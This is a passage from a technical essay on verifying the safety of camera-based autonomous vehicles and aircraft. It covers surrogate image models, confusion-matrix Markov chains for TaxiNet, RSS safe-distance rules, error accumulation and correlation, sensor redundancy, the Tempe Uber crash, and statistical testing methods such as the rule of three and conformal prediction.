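The runway images have only 128 pixels. Cai and colleagues introduced a harder test with images of 32 × 32 pixels, in which a car must stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. A GAN generates the images from the distance and four latent variables. The starting distance ranges from 0 to 60 metres and the speed from 0 to 30 metres a second. A grid divides these starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres a second.

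At first, most of the difficulty came from rounding. After each step, the verifier rounds the set of reachable states up to whole cells. A car moving at 0.3 metres a second covers only 1.5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second, but the verifier has to count the whole next cell as reachable, and that cell extends up to 0.6 metres closer to the obstacle. After enough steps, the rounding alone makes the verifier count a collision as reachable for an almost stationary car that starts 60 metres away. Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe when they rounded after every step. When they analysed up to three steps at a time before rounding, they proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found crashes in 3,463 others, and 3,868 remained unresolved.

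Running the controller 10 times a second instead of 20 made it somewhat worse but much easier to verify. The car crashed from 1.7% more cells, but the share of open cells fell from 38.7% to 7.4% because there were fewer steps to round.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, closed the remaining gap. Their procedure first simulates thousands of random starts in each cell to look for crashes. Where it finds none, it computes bounds on where the car can go, splits cells whose bounds are too loose, and finally works backwards from the collision states to show that the car cannot reach them. The backward step proved more than half of the safe cells safe.

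| Surrogate | Verification by | Proved safe | Crash found | Open | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New image model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Every cell in the grey benchmark therefore has either a proof or a crash. However, many of these verdicts depend little on the camera. According to the constants that Akinwande and colleagues give, the car slows by 2.53 metres per second every second without braking, and by 7.93 with full braking. At those rates, it stops in time without braking from about 39% of the starting states, and even full braking cannot prevent a crash from about 32%. The images can change the outcome only in the remaining 30% or so, roughly 3,000 cells.

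### How closely does the surrogate match?

Akinwande and colleagues compared the generated images with 2,487 frames from the driving simulator CARLA. They used structural similarity, a score that compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical images. The GAN in the fully solved benchmark scored 0.449. It reproduced the average brightness of the scene but not its structure. The score may be low partly because the GAN's training data, which are unpublished, show different scenes from those in the comparison.

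Their own colour model scored 0.823 with fewer than 30,000 parameters. They call it a stochastic world model, although it only draws images and, unlike the world models used for planning, does not predict the results of actions. Its one latent variable is the height of the sun, from the horizon to directly overhead, so a proof about the model covers a stated range of sunlight in one simulated town. That is easier to interpret than a proof about the GAN, which covers four numbers between −0.01 and 0.01 that have no physical meaning. But the colour proof is incomplete, with 1,822 of the 1,825 open cells still to be analysed. The team estimates that the whole benchmark will take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

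The colour results also depend on a change to the perception network. The network released with the benchmark uses attention, a mechanism that combines information from across the whole image and is difficult to bound. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring pixels. To measure the difference, they gave each of three networks about 10 GPU-hours on the same block of cells:

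| Perception network | Parameters | Average distance error | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.384 m | 120 |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 0.383 m | 55 |
| Attention, released size | 1.73 million | 0.166 m | 10 |

The most accurate network was the hardest to verify, so an engineer who needs a complete proof has a reason to install a network with more than twice the error. The less accurate network might still be the better choice, but the proof cannot show that it is, because it covers only errors that the network makes on generated images.

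Akinwande and colleagues state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces." The camera in their tests was a simulator, so a proof about a real car would need two such guarantees, one relating the surrogate to the simulator and one relating the simulator to the real road. They also compute the bounds in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and do not claim that rounding errors are harmless. The proof therefore also depends on trusting the bounding software, though engineers are much better at checking arithmetic than at checking a camera model.

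A surrogate can be useful despite a low similarity score. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that it has to match the camera only in what the controller responds to. The runway condition above also compares estimates, not images. If the generated car has the wrong colour but the network still estimates the right distance, the error is harmless. But a generated image can score well and still lack a small reflection that would mislead the network on a real road. A better test would compare the network's outputs on real and generated images of the same state. Katz and colleagues plotted such outputs for the runway and found similar errors on both kinds of image, but a sample cannot show that the match holds for all images.

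### An error table in place of camera and network

Generating images becomes impractical when the perception network is large. Boeing's experimental taxiing system uses TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces both the camera and TaxiNet with a table of how often the network makes each kind of mistake.

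They had 11,108 images for which the aircraft's true position and heading were known. They divided headings into three ranges (straight, left and right) and sideways positions into five, and counted how often TaxiNet's estimate fell into each range. The result is called a confusion matrix. For heading, it looks like this:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Total |
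|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing the first row by its total gives the surrogate's probabilities for an aircraft that is heading straight, which are 0.675 for the estimate "straight", 0.304 for "left" and 0.021 for "right". The same calculation for the other rows and for sideways position completes the surrogate. The surrogate and simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's motion together form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

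Suppose an aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight. For this position, the other matrix gives probabilities of 0.842 for the estimate "centre", 0.010 for "left of centre" and 0.148 for "right of centre". The controller goes straight, turns left or turns right depending on the pair of estimates. Summed over all the combinations, the probability is 0.61 that it correctly goes straight, 0.27 that it turns right and 0.12 that it turns left. After a mistaken right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right. The probability that the controller then turns right again, which in the model exceeds the permitted 35 degrees, is 0.037. The aircraft therefore has roughly a 1% chance (0.27 × 0.037) of turning too far within its first two steps.

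A model checker performs this calculation for all states and many steps. The query for leaving the taxiway is

P=? [ F (cte = −1) ].

Here cte is the cross-track error, the sideways distance from the centre line, and a value of −1 means any distance over 8 metres. F means "eventually", and P=? denotes the probability to be computed. The model checker PRISM computed this probability for a 30-step run in less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop. The size of the network does not matter, because the model includes only its table.

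The answer is exact for the Markov chain, but it applies to the aircraft only under further premises. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of images does not change over time and that the test images are representative, independent samples from it. The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent of each other, and it draws new errors at every step, although a real network may repeat a mistake over many frames. Because TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in the test images, the model treats that mistake as impossible.

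### Bright and dark images

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) examined the premise of a fixed distribution by splitting the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. The kinds of mistake also differed. In dark images of an aircraft on the centre line and heading straight, TaxiNet gave the correct position and heading 499 times, and the correct position but a left heading 621 times. In bright images, the corresponding counts were 964 and 44.

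Watson and colleagues then built a separate Markov chain for each kind of lighting and calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 steps. They assumed with over 90% probability that the aircraft starts on the line, heading straight, and took the worst case for the remaining probability.

| Lighting, first 20 steps | Lighting, last 20 steps | Probability of error |
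|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled table | Pooled table | 30.7% |

The pooled table combines all the images, as Păsăreanu and colleagues had done. It describes an aircraft under lighting that is redrawn at random at every step, which never happens on a real taxiway. If the separate tables are right, the pooled result of 30.7% is about ten times too high for a bright run and far too low for a dark one. Watson and colleagues warn that their models are coarse and that readers should treat the error probabilities with caution. The differences between the rows are more informative than the individual values.

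Separate tables replace the single fixed distribution with a list of conditions, each with its own data. An expert has to draw up the list, and tables for bright and dark images do not cover fog or a wet lens. The order of the conditions matters less, because Watson and colleagues prove a bound on the error for any sequence of bright and dark stretches, given a suitable start. But the bound is too high to support a claim of safety. It is 1 − (1 − 0.306)ᵏ for k stretches of 20 steps, which comes to 84% for five stretches.

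### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the probability of an error, to allow for sampling error, but their software could not get beyond four steps within two hours. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) point to a further problem, which is that the network's accuracy can change within a range of states for which a table has only one entry.

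Their example is another emergency-braking system, which brakes only when a network detects the obstacle. In one test they simulated a detector whose true detection rate depends on the distance x in metres:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))).

This rate is 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. Suppose the table has a single entry for distances between 30 and 40 metres. With unlimited data spread evenly over that range, the entry would be 50% and its confidence interval would shrink to almost nothing. But 50% is wrong at nearly every distance in the range. More data cannot correct this error, because it comes from grouping the distances.

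Cleaveland and colleagues build their surrogate by dividing the distances into bins. For each bin, they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion that never has less than its stated coverage. To be 95% confident about 20 bins together, they would require 99.75% confidence for each, since the chances of error add up to at most 5%. They then widen each interval to allow for changes within the bin, which they estimate by fitting a smooth curve, a logistic regression, to all the data and measuring how much it rises or falls across the bin. In the example, the curve changes by about 24 percentage points between 30 and 40 metres, so an interval around 50% would widen to roughly 26% to 74%.

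The result is an interval Markov model, like the one Peper and colleagues build, with an interval for each unknown probability. A model checker computes the lowest and highest probabilities of safety that the intervals allow. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, the true probability lies between these bounds. The theorem also requires a conservative model of the controller and the physics, and it assumes that the true detection rate changes within a bin by no more than the fitted curve indicates. They report that this assumption largely held in their case studies and leave its theoretical study to future work. The curve is therefore another uncertified learned component, although it is far simpler than the detector.

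They tested the method in CARLA with the widely used object detector YOLO11. To build the surrogate, they collected 181,000 detection results from 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres a second. They then ran the complete braking system 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres a second, and the car crashed in 330 runs. This put the true probability of safety between about 30% and 38%, with 95% confidence. Models with a single detection rate per bin did not produce a range containing the true value at any bin width. Confidence intervals without the extra widening worked only for small bins. The full method worked for every bin width they tried, but its ranges became very wide for large bins.

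This is good evidence that interval models are safer to rely on than single estimates. It is weaker evidence for the stated confidence level, because a Clopper–Pearson interval assumes independent trials. The 181,000 results came from only 500 drives, about 360 frames each, and a detector that misses a car in one frame is likely to miss it in the next.

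## How does an error in the learned part travel through the guarantee?

An error bound, a perception contract and a generated runway all limit what perception may do in a proof. Because a proof gives no information once the real network exceeds its limit, a cautious engineer counts every failed premise as harm:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm given that the premises hold) + P(a premise fails).

Suppose a proof shows that the braking car cannot crash while the premises hold. For a given drive, engineers estimate a 0.1% chance that the brakes are weak, a 0.1% chance that the car starts too fast or too close, and a 2% chance that the network overestimates the distance by more than 3 metres. The chance that at least one premise fails is at most the sum, 2.2%, so the chance of a crash is also at most 2.2%. A better proof cannot lower this bound, because the existing one already rules out any crash while the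 premises hold.

The true risk may be much smaller. If only one in ten of the network's large errors leads to a crash, perception contributes 0.2% rather than 2%, but the one-in-ten figure needs evidence. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) combines perception failures with failures of the driving policy, the software that decides how to drive. In that model, safety depended mostly on how often the policy failed when perception was working, because perception failures were rare and caused an accident only when they coincided with a policy failure. The result would change if perception failed more often.

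The 2% can also describe two kinds of uncertainty. If the network makes a large error on 2% of drives, the proof's premise will be false on about 20 of a fleet's 1,000 drives. If the engineers are 98% sure that the network never makes such an error, there are probably no such drives, but if the engineers are wrong, the proof may fail for the whole fleet at once. The confidence levels that Peper and colleagues attach to their models express the second kind of uncertainty.

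### An error in a value

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, do not promise that a car will never be in an accident, since a car in the middle lane cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it. They aim to prove that a car following the rules never causes one. The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front, and it requires a gap of at least

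d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

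Once the gap is too small, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over successive periods of driving that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proves that no collisions occur along the direction of travel.

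Suppose both cars are driving at 20 metres a second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The required gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. The table shows what happens if the rear car keeps this gap according to its perception system, but one input is wrong.

| Perception error | True gap | Gap needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m | 56.5 m | 0 |
| Distance reported 5 m too long | 51.5 m | 56.5 m | 5.0 m |
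| Front car really at 15 m/s | 56.5 m | 67.4 m | 10.9 m |
| Response half a second late | 56.5 m | 73.4 m | 16.9 m |
| Front car really stationary | 56.5 m | 81.5 m | 25.0 m |
| Front car not detected | any | 56.5 m | no limit |

An error in distance passes through the formula unchanged, but the error of 5 metres a second in the third row produces a shortfall of 10.9 metres. If the front car then brakes as hard as the formula allows and the rear car responds as weakly as it allows, they collide at about 9 metres a second. If the rear car brakes at 5 metres per second squared instead of 4, it stops a metre short of the front car. The worst-case assumptions about braking can therefore hide a perception error in most test drives.

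A designer can add a margin for errors of limited size, as with the barrier functions. If the speed estimate is never more than 5 metres a second too high, the car can subtract 5 from it and keep a distance of 67.4 metres. A margin doesn't help in the last row, where the network doesn't detect the front car, because the software then has no v_f to put into the formula and never applies the rule. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes this point about RSS, and *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) treats failed detections separately from the bounded state errors that robust barrier functions cover.

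Some recent work adapts the gap to the conditions. *VLM-CASE* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to assess the driving context, adds the margin

(d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

to the RSS gap. Here v is the car's speed, o is a score for how well the car can see ahead, and d₀, τ and α are constants. With perfect visibility, o is 1 and the margin disappears. This gives the car more room in fog. Like ATOM-CBF's margin, it is only as good as its score, and because it applies to a following distance, it helps only once the system has found a car to follow.

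The formula also has premises about the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than B, the assumed maximum, the proof breaks and there might be an accident. A very large B would be safer but would make the car treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, so they want regulators to choose the values. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) considers dividing the operating conditions into narrow sets, each with its own values. There is still some probability that the selected set doesn't cover the road the car is on, in which case a premise could again be false.

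### Errors that add up over a drive

A guarantee for a whole drive covers many steps, and the permitted error counts again at each one. Suppose a model gives the probability of each possible next state. At any single step, for any state and action, its probability for any set of next states differs from the true one by at most ε. Let Δₜ be the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability for any event in the first t steps. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, prove that such differences at most add up. The histories already differ by up to Δₜ₋₁, and one more step adds at most ε:

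Δₜ ≤ Δₜ₋₁ + ε, and therefore Δ_T ≤ Tε.

"The car stays safe for T steps" is one such event, so its real probability may be lower than the model's by as much as Tε. With ε = 0.001 and ten steps a second, the gap could reach 0.32 after 320 steps, or 32 seconds. If a model checker had computed a 99.9% chance of safety over that time, the guarantee for the real car would be only 67.9%. After 1,000 steps, the gap could reach 1, and the guaranteed probability would be zero.

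This bound is not too pessimistic. If the model leaves out a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of a skid that ends in a crash, the chance of at least one skid in 320 steps is 27%. *RECREG* (2026), on blocking unsafe actions while a system learns by trial and error, works backwards from a total error of ε over H steps to a maximum error of ε/H per step. Keeping the total to 1% over an hour at ten steps a second would require a model error of at most about 3 in 10 million per step.

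The accumulated error can stay bounded over time. Rabiei and colleagues trained a policy to steer a simulated quadrotor, using a simplified model in which the quadrotor reaches any commanded tilt instantly. On the full system, a second controller makes the tilt follow the command, and its tracking error shrinks by a fixed factor at each step while the command stays constant. If a mismatch starts at 0.001 and shrinks by a tenth at every step, the mismatches over all steps never add up to more than 0.01, however long the flight. They prove a bound of this kind for commands whose total change is limited. In their simulations, unsafe flights occurred only with slow, weakly damped tilt controllers.

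A camera network usually has no such second controller to reduce its error from one image to the next. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build a shield, a monitor that blocks risky actions, for systems such as TaxiNet. They use labelled images to compute an interval for the probability of each perception output in each true state. The shield tracks which states the vehicle might be in and how likely each is. An action is acceptable if it keeps the vehicle in a safe set with probability at least γ. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable with probability at least β under every perception model inside the intervals.

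The guarantee over H steps is (βγ)^H. If β and γ are both 0.99, it is 67% for 20 steps and 13% for 100. It applies only if the true perception probabilities lie inside the intervals, and Scarbro and Mangal compute a separate confidence level, λ, for that condition. Like other confidence levels of this kind, λ does not cover later changes that move the probabilities outside the intervals.

### Errors that come in runs

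Adding up errors requires no assumption about how they are related. Multiplying them does, and the assumption can change the answer enormously. TaxiNet misjudged 32.5% of the test images with a straight heading. In the model that Păsăreanu and colleagues built, with a fresh error at each step, ten wrong estimates in a row have a probability of 0.325¹⁰, or about 1 in 76,000. Other patterns of error have the same average rate:

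| How the errors arise | Average error rate | Chance of ten wrong in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently at every frame | 32.5% | 1 in 76,000 |
| Half the runs dark (60% wrong), half bright (5% wrong) | 32.5% | 1 in 330 |
| 32.5% of runs dark (always wrong), the rest never wrong | 32.5% | 1 in 3 |

The confusion matrix for the pooled images would be the same in all three cases. In the second row, the frames depend on each other only through the lighting, and this mild dependence alone makes the run of errors about 230 times more likely.

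Assuming that errors are independent doesn't always make a system look safer than it is. If a single wrong frame could cause harm, the first row would be the worst, with a 98% chance of at least one error in ten frames, against 32.5% in the last row. But a moving vehicle can usually tolerate one wrong frame. The braking car travels 2 metres between frames, so one missed frame delays braking by 2 metres. Ten missed frames in a row use up 20 of its 30 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 16 metres a second.

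Real detectors make long runs of errors. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines a scene from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, in which a detector missed a vehicle ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. Even if the detector missed half of all vehicles, the probability of 38 independent misses in a row would be about 1 in 275 billion. The braking needed to avoid a crash reached the metric's cap of 10 metres per second squared, but a gentle lane change would also have avoided one.

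Engineers can design for gaps in perception. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes missed detections in the design of a car-following controller. In simulation, the controller settled smoothly at the desired distance even though perception kept dropping out. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* assigns a detection probability to each new measurement and has the robot take several before it moves on. With a detection probability of 80%, five independent measurements all miss a hazard about once in 3,000 cases. That estimate doesn't hold if the hazard is invisible in the current light, because repeated photographs from the same spot will all miss it.

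### Redundant sensors

Carmakers often combine cameras, radar and lidar (laser-based distance sensing). If each sensor misses a hazard once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, two of them will both miss it once in 10 billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a cautious version of this argument. They want fewer than one safety-critical sensing mistake per billion hours, and testing for that directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. They propose three subsystems, based on different technologies, that vote on whether a situation is dangerous.

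They do not require full independence. They assume that, for any two subsystems, the probability of failing together is at most c times the product of their separate probabilities. Full independence corresponds to c = 1. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p of missing a danger and at most p of reporting a false one, the vote is wrong with probability at most

6cp².

If c is near 1 and p is 10⁻⁵ per hour, this is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Engineers could then test each subsystem separately on about 100,000 hours of driving.

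The guarantee depends on c. If one in ten of the misses in two subsystems has a shared cause, they miss a danger together with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the target, and c is at least 10,000. Testing each subsystem separately would not reveal this, and measuring such rare joint failures directly would require the mileage that the argument is supposed to make unnecessary. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) likewise concludes that, for redundant software at very high reliability, experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence, and the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

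In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption at failure rates high enough to measure. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately, using the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

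Their counts also give values of c for individual pairs. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times. Version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 936 times, including on all 323 of those inputs. If the two versions failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3, so c is about 1,070. Other pairs never failed together. Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when precision is limited.

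Voting still made failures about 19 times rarer. By Knight and Leveson's counts, a single version fails on about 700 inputs per million, while two or more versions in a group of three would fail on about 37, averaged over all possible groups. If the versions failed independently, that figure would be about 1, and voting would make failures more than 600 times rarer.

Knight and Leveson note that the result concerns one small application and does not show that the method never works. The result also does not transfer directly to sensors, which can differ more than two programs for the same task. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras are impaired by bad weather but not confused by metal objects. They expect fog to affect cameras and lidar differently, making cameras miss objects and lidar report objects that aren't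 there.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that reasoning from sensor redundancy is sound for isolated conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar. It is less reliable for faults in anything the sensors share. A software delay can corrupt data before the system combines them, and a calibration error can shift objects to the wrong place while every sensor appears to be working. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than the number of sensors.

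Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program again, because language models have made them easy to write. Versions from one model, or perception networks trained on the same images, may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental automated driving system killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had claimed a formal guarantee for the car, but the crash is relevant because the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed, almost second by second, how unstable classification led to a late response (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

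| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
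| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, and the system reported no sensor fault. But whenever the software changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore had no record of her movement across the road and repeatedly treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

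At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres a second. At the system's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in about 29 metres. When the software recognised the emergency 2.7 seconds later, the car could no longer stop in time within that limit. A safe-distance rule that relied on the software's predictions would not have triggered braking any earlier, however rigorous its proof.

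The system also held back braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, because Uber was worried about sudden braking for hazards that didn't exist. It then began to slow the car only gradually, and the car struck the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour (17 metres a second).

The main backup was the human operator, who looked down towards a mobile phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so this backup's failure was not independent of the system it backed up. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it.

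After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that applies the RSS stopping distance using two perception channels, the second of which reacts to obstacles of any class, including animals and debris. To avoid braking for harmless clutter, it ignores objects outside the car's intended path. With the second channel, the guard doesn't need a correct label, but it still has to locate the object correctly. In Tempe, the system did not place the pedestrian even partly in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

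## Can testing supply the missing error bound?

The braking car's proof holds only if the network never overestimates the distance by more than 3 metres. Nobody can prove this about a camera network, but engineers can drive towards obstacles and compare the network's estimates with distances measured by laser. They can count the larger overestimates in this sample and, with some further assumptions, derive a limit on how often they will occur in future, but they can't prove that none will occur.

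### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a network fails on each image with probability p, independently of the other images. It then gets through n images without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a clean run of 100 images still has a probability of 37%, so such a run is weak evidence that p is any lower. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians look for the p at which the run would have had a probability of only 5%:

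(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n.

Păsăreanu and colleagues had 629 images of an aircraft far to the right of the centre line. TaxiNet did not place the aircraft left of the line in any of them. Their model takes its probabilities from such counts, so it gives this mistake a probability of zero. By the rule of three, however, a rate of up to 0.48% per frame, or about one frame in 210, is compatible with the data.

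If the aircraft is far to the right and heading straight, and the network classifies it as on the left and heading straight, the controller turns right and the aircraft leaves the taxiway in a single step. Leaving this mistake out of the model makes little difference for TaxiNet, because the model already includes another mistake that causes the same turn. With the aircraft in that position, the network outputs "centre" with probability 0.24 and a left heading with probability 0.304, and the two errors together make the controller turn right. The model therefore already gives the aircraft a 7.3% chance of leaving the taxiway at that step, and the unseen mistake would raise this to at most about 7.7%. For a much better network, assigning the unseen mistake zero probability could matter a great deal. If the modelled errors had a combined probability of only 0.01%, the unseen one could be almost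 50 times as likely.

Confidence intervals would normally allow for mistakes that testing did not reveal, but Păsăreanu and colleagues left these mistakes out of their intervals too. Including them slowed one calculation from 6 seconds to 141 and made most of the others infeasible. The results hardly differed in the one case where they could compare both versions, but that case concerned the risk of turning too far in a very short run. According to their code, an aircraft that starts on the centre line has no time to act from the far-right position in such a run, so the comparison could not show the effect of this zero.

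The rule of three also requires the images to be independent. If the 629 images came from 20 passes along the taxiway, with nearly identical frames in each pass, the effective number of trials could be closer to 20. The limit would then be about 14%.

### The cost of very low failure rates

The rule also gives the number of trials a target requires. A target of one miss in a thousand takes 3,000 trials without a miss, and one in a million takes 3 million. For Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' target of one sensing mistake per billion hours, a car would have to drive 3 billion hours without a mistake.

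Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, analyze a similar aviation requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails, so seeing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. If the system receives ten inputs a second, the permitted failure probability per input is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

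Software usually improves as testers remove bugs, and Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from this improvement instead of waiting. Their data came from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement once testers had removed 23 bugs, but the last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

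Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing yields less and less. Frequent faults show up early and testers remove them, which leaves the rare ones. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They do not regard the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour as absurd, because for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years it amounts to roughly a 10% chance of one such failure. They conclude that no method existed at the time to validate such low failure rates for complex software.

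Two of their warnings apply especially to learned components. First, test results predict reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of use, and nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Second, a repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long failure-free run before they can trust the repaired program as much as the old one. Retraining a perception network changes many of its parameters at once, so a failure-free run by the old network is weak evidence about the new one.

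Many components don't need such extreme reliability, especially those that rarely have to act. Suppose a car meets a dangerous obstacle once in 1,000 hours and its emergency brake misses one obstacle in 1,000. The brake would then miss one obstacle per million hours of driving. If it had no misses in 3,000 independent encounters, we could say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most one in 1,000. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that one can justify scientifically "relatively modest", and a miss rate of one in 1,000 is within that range. The harder task is to assemble 3,000 encounters that resemble those the car will have on real roads.

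### Conformal prediction

So far the error bound was fixed at 3 metres, and the tests measured how often the network exceeded it. Conformal prediction instead lets the engineer choose an acceptable miss rate α and computes an error bound from data. For the braking car, the method has four steps.

1. Choose a score that measures how wrong an estimate is. Here the score is the estimated distance minus the true distance, since only overestimates are dangerous.
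2. Compute the score for N labelled images that played no part in training, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. These images are the calibration set.
3. Calculate k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and let q be the k-th lowest score.
4. When a new image arrives, subtract q from the network's estimate. The true distance is at least this large with probability 1 − α or more.

The last step assumes only that the new score and the N old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent samples from an unchanging source satisfy this. Under this assumption, the new score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest k with probability at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The argument uses no facts about the network or the shape of its error distribution, which makes the method attractive for components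 that nobody can analyse.

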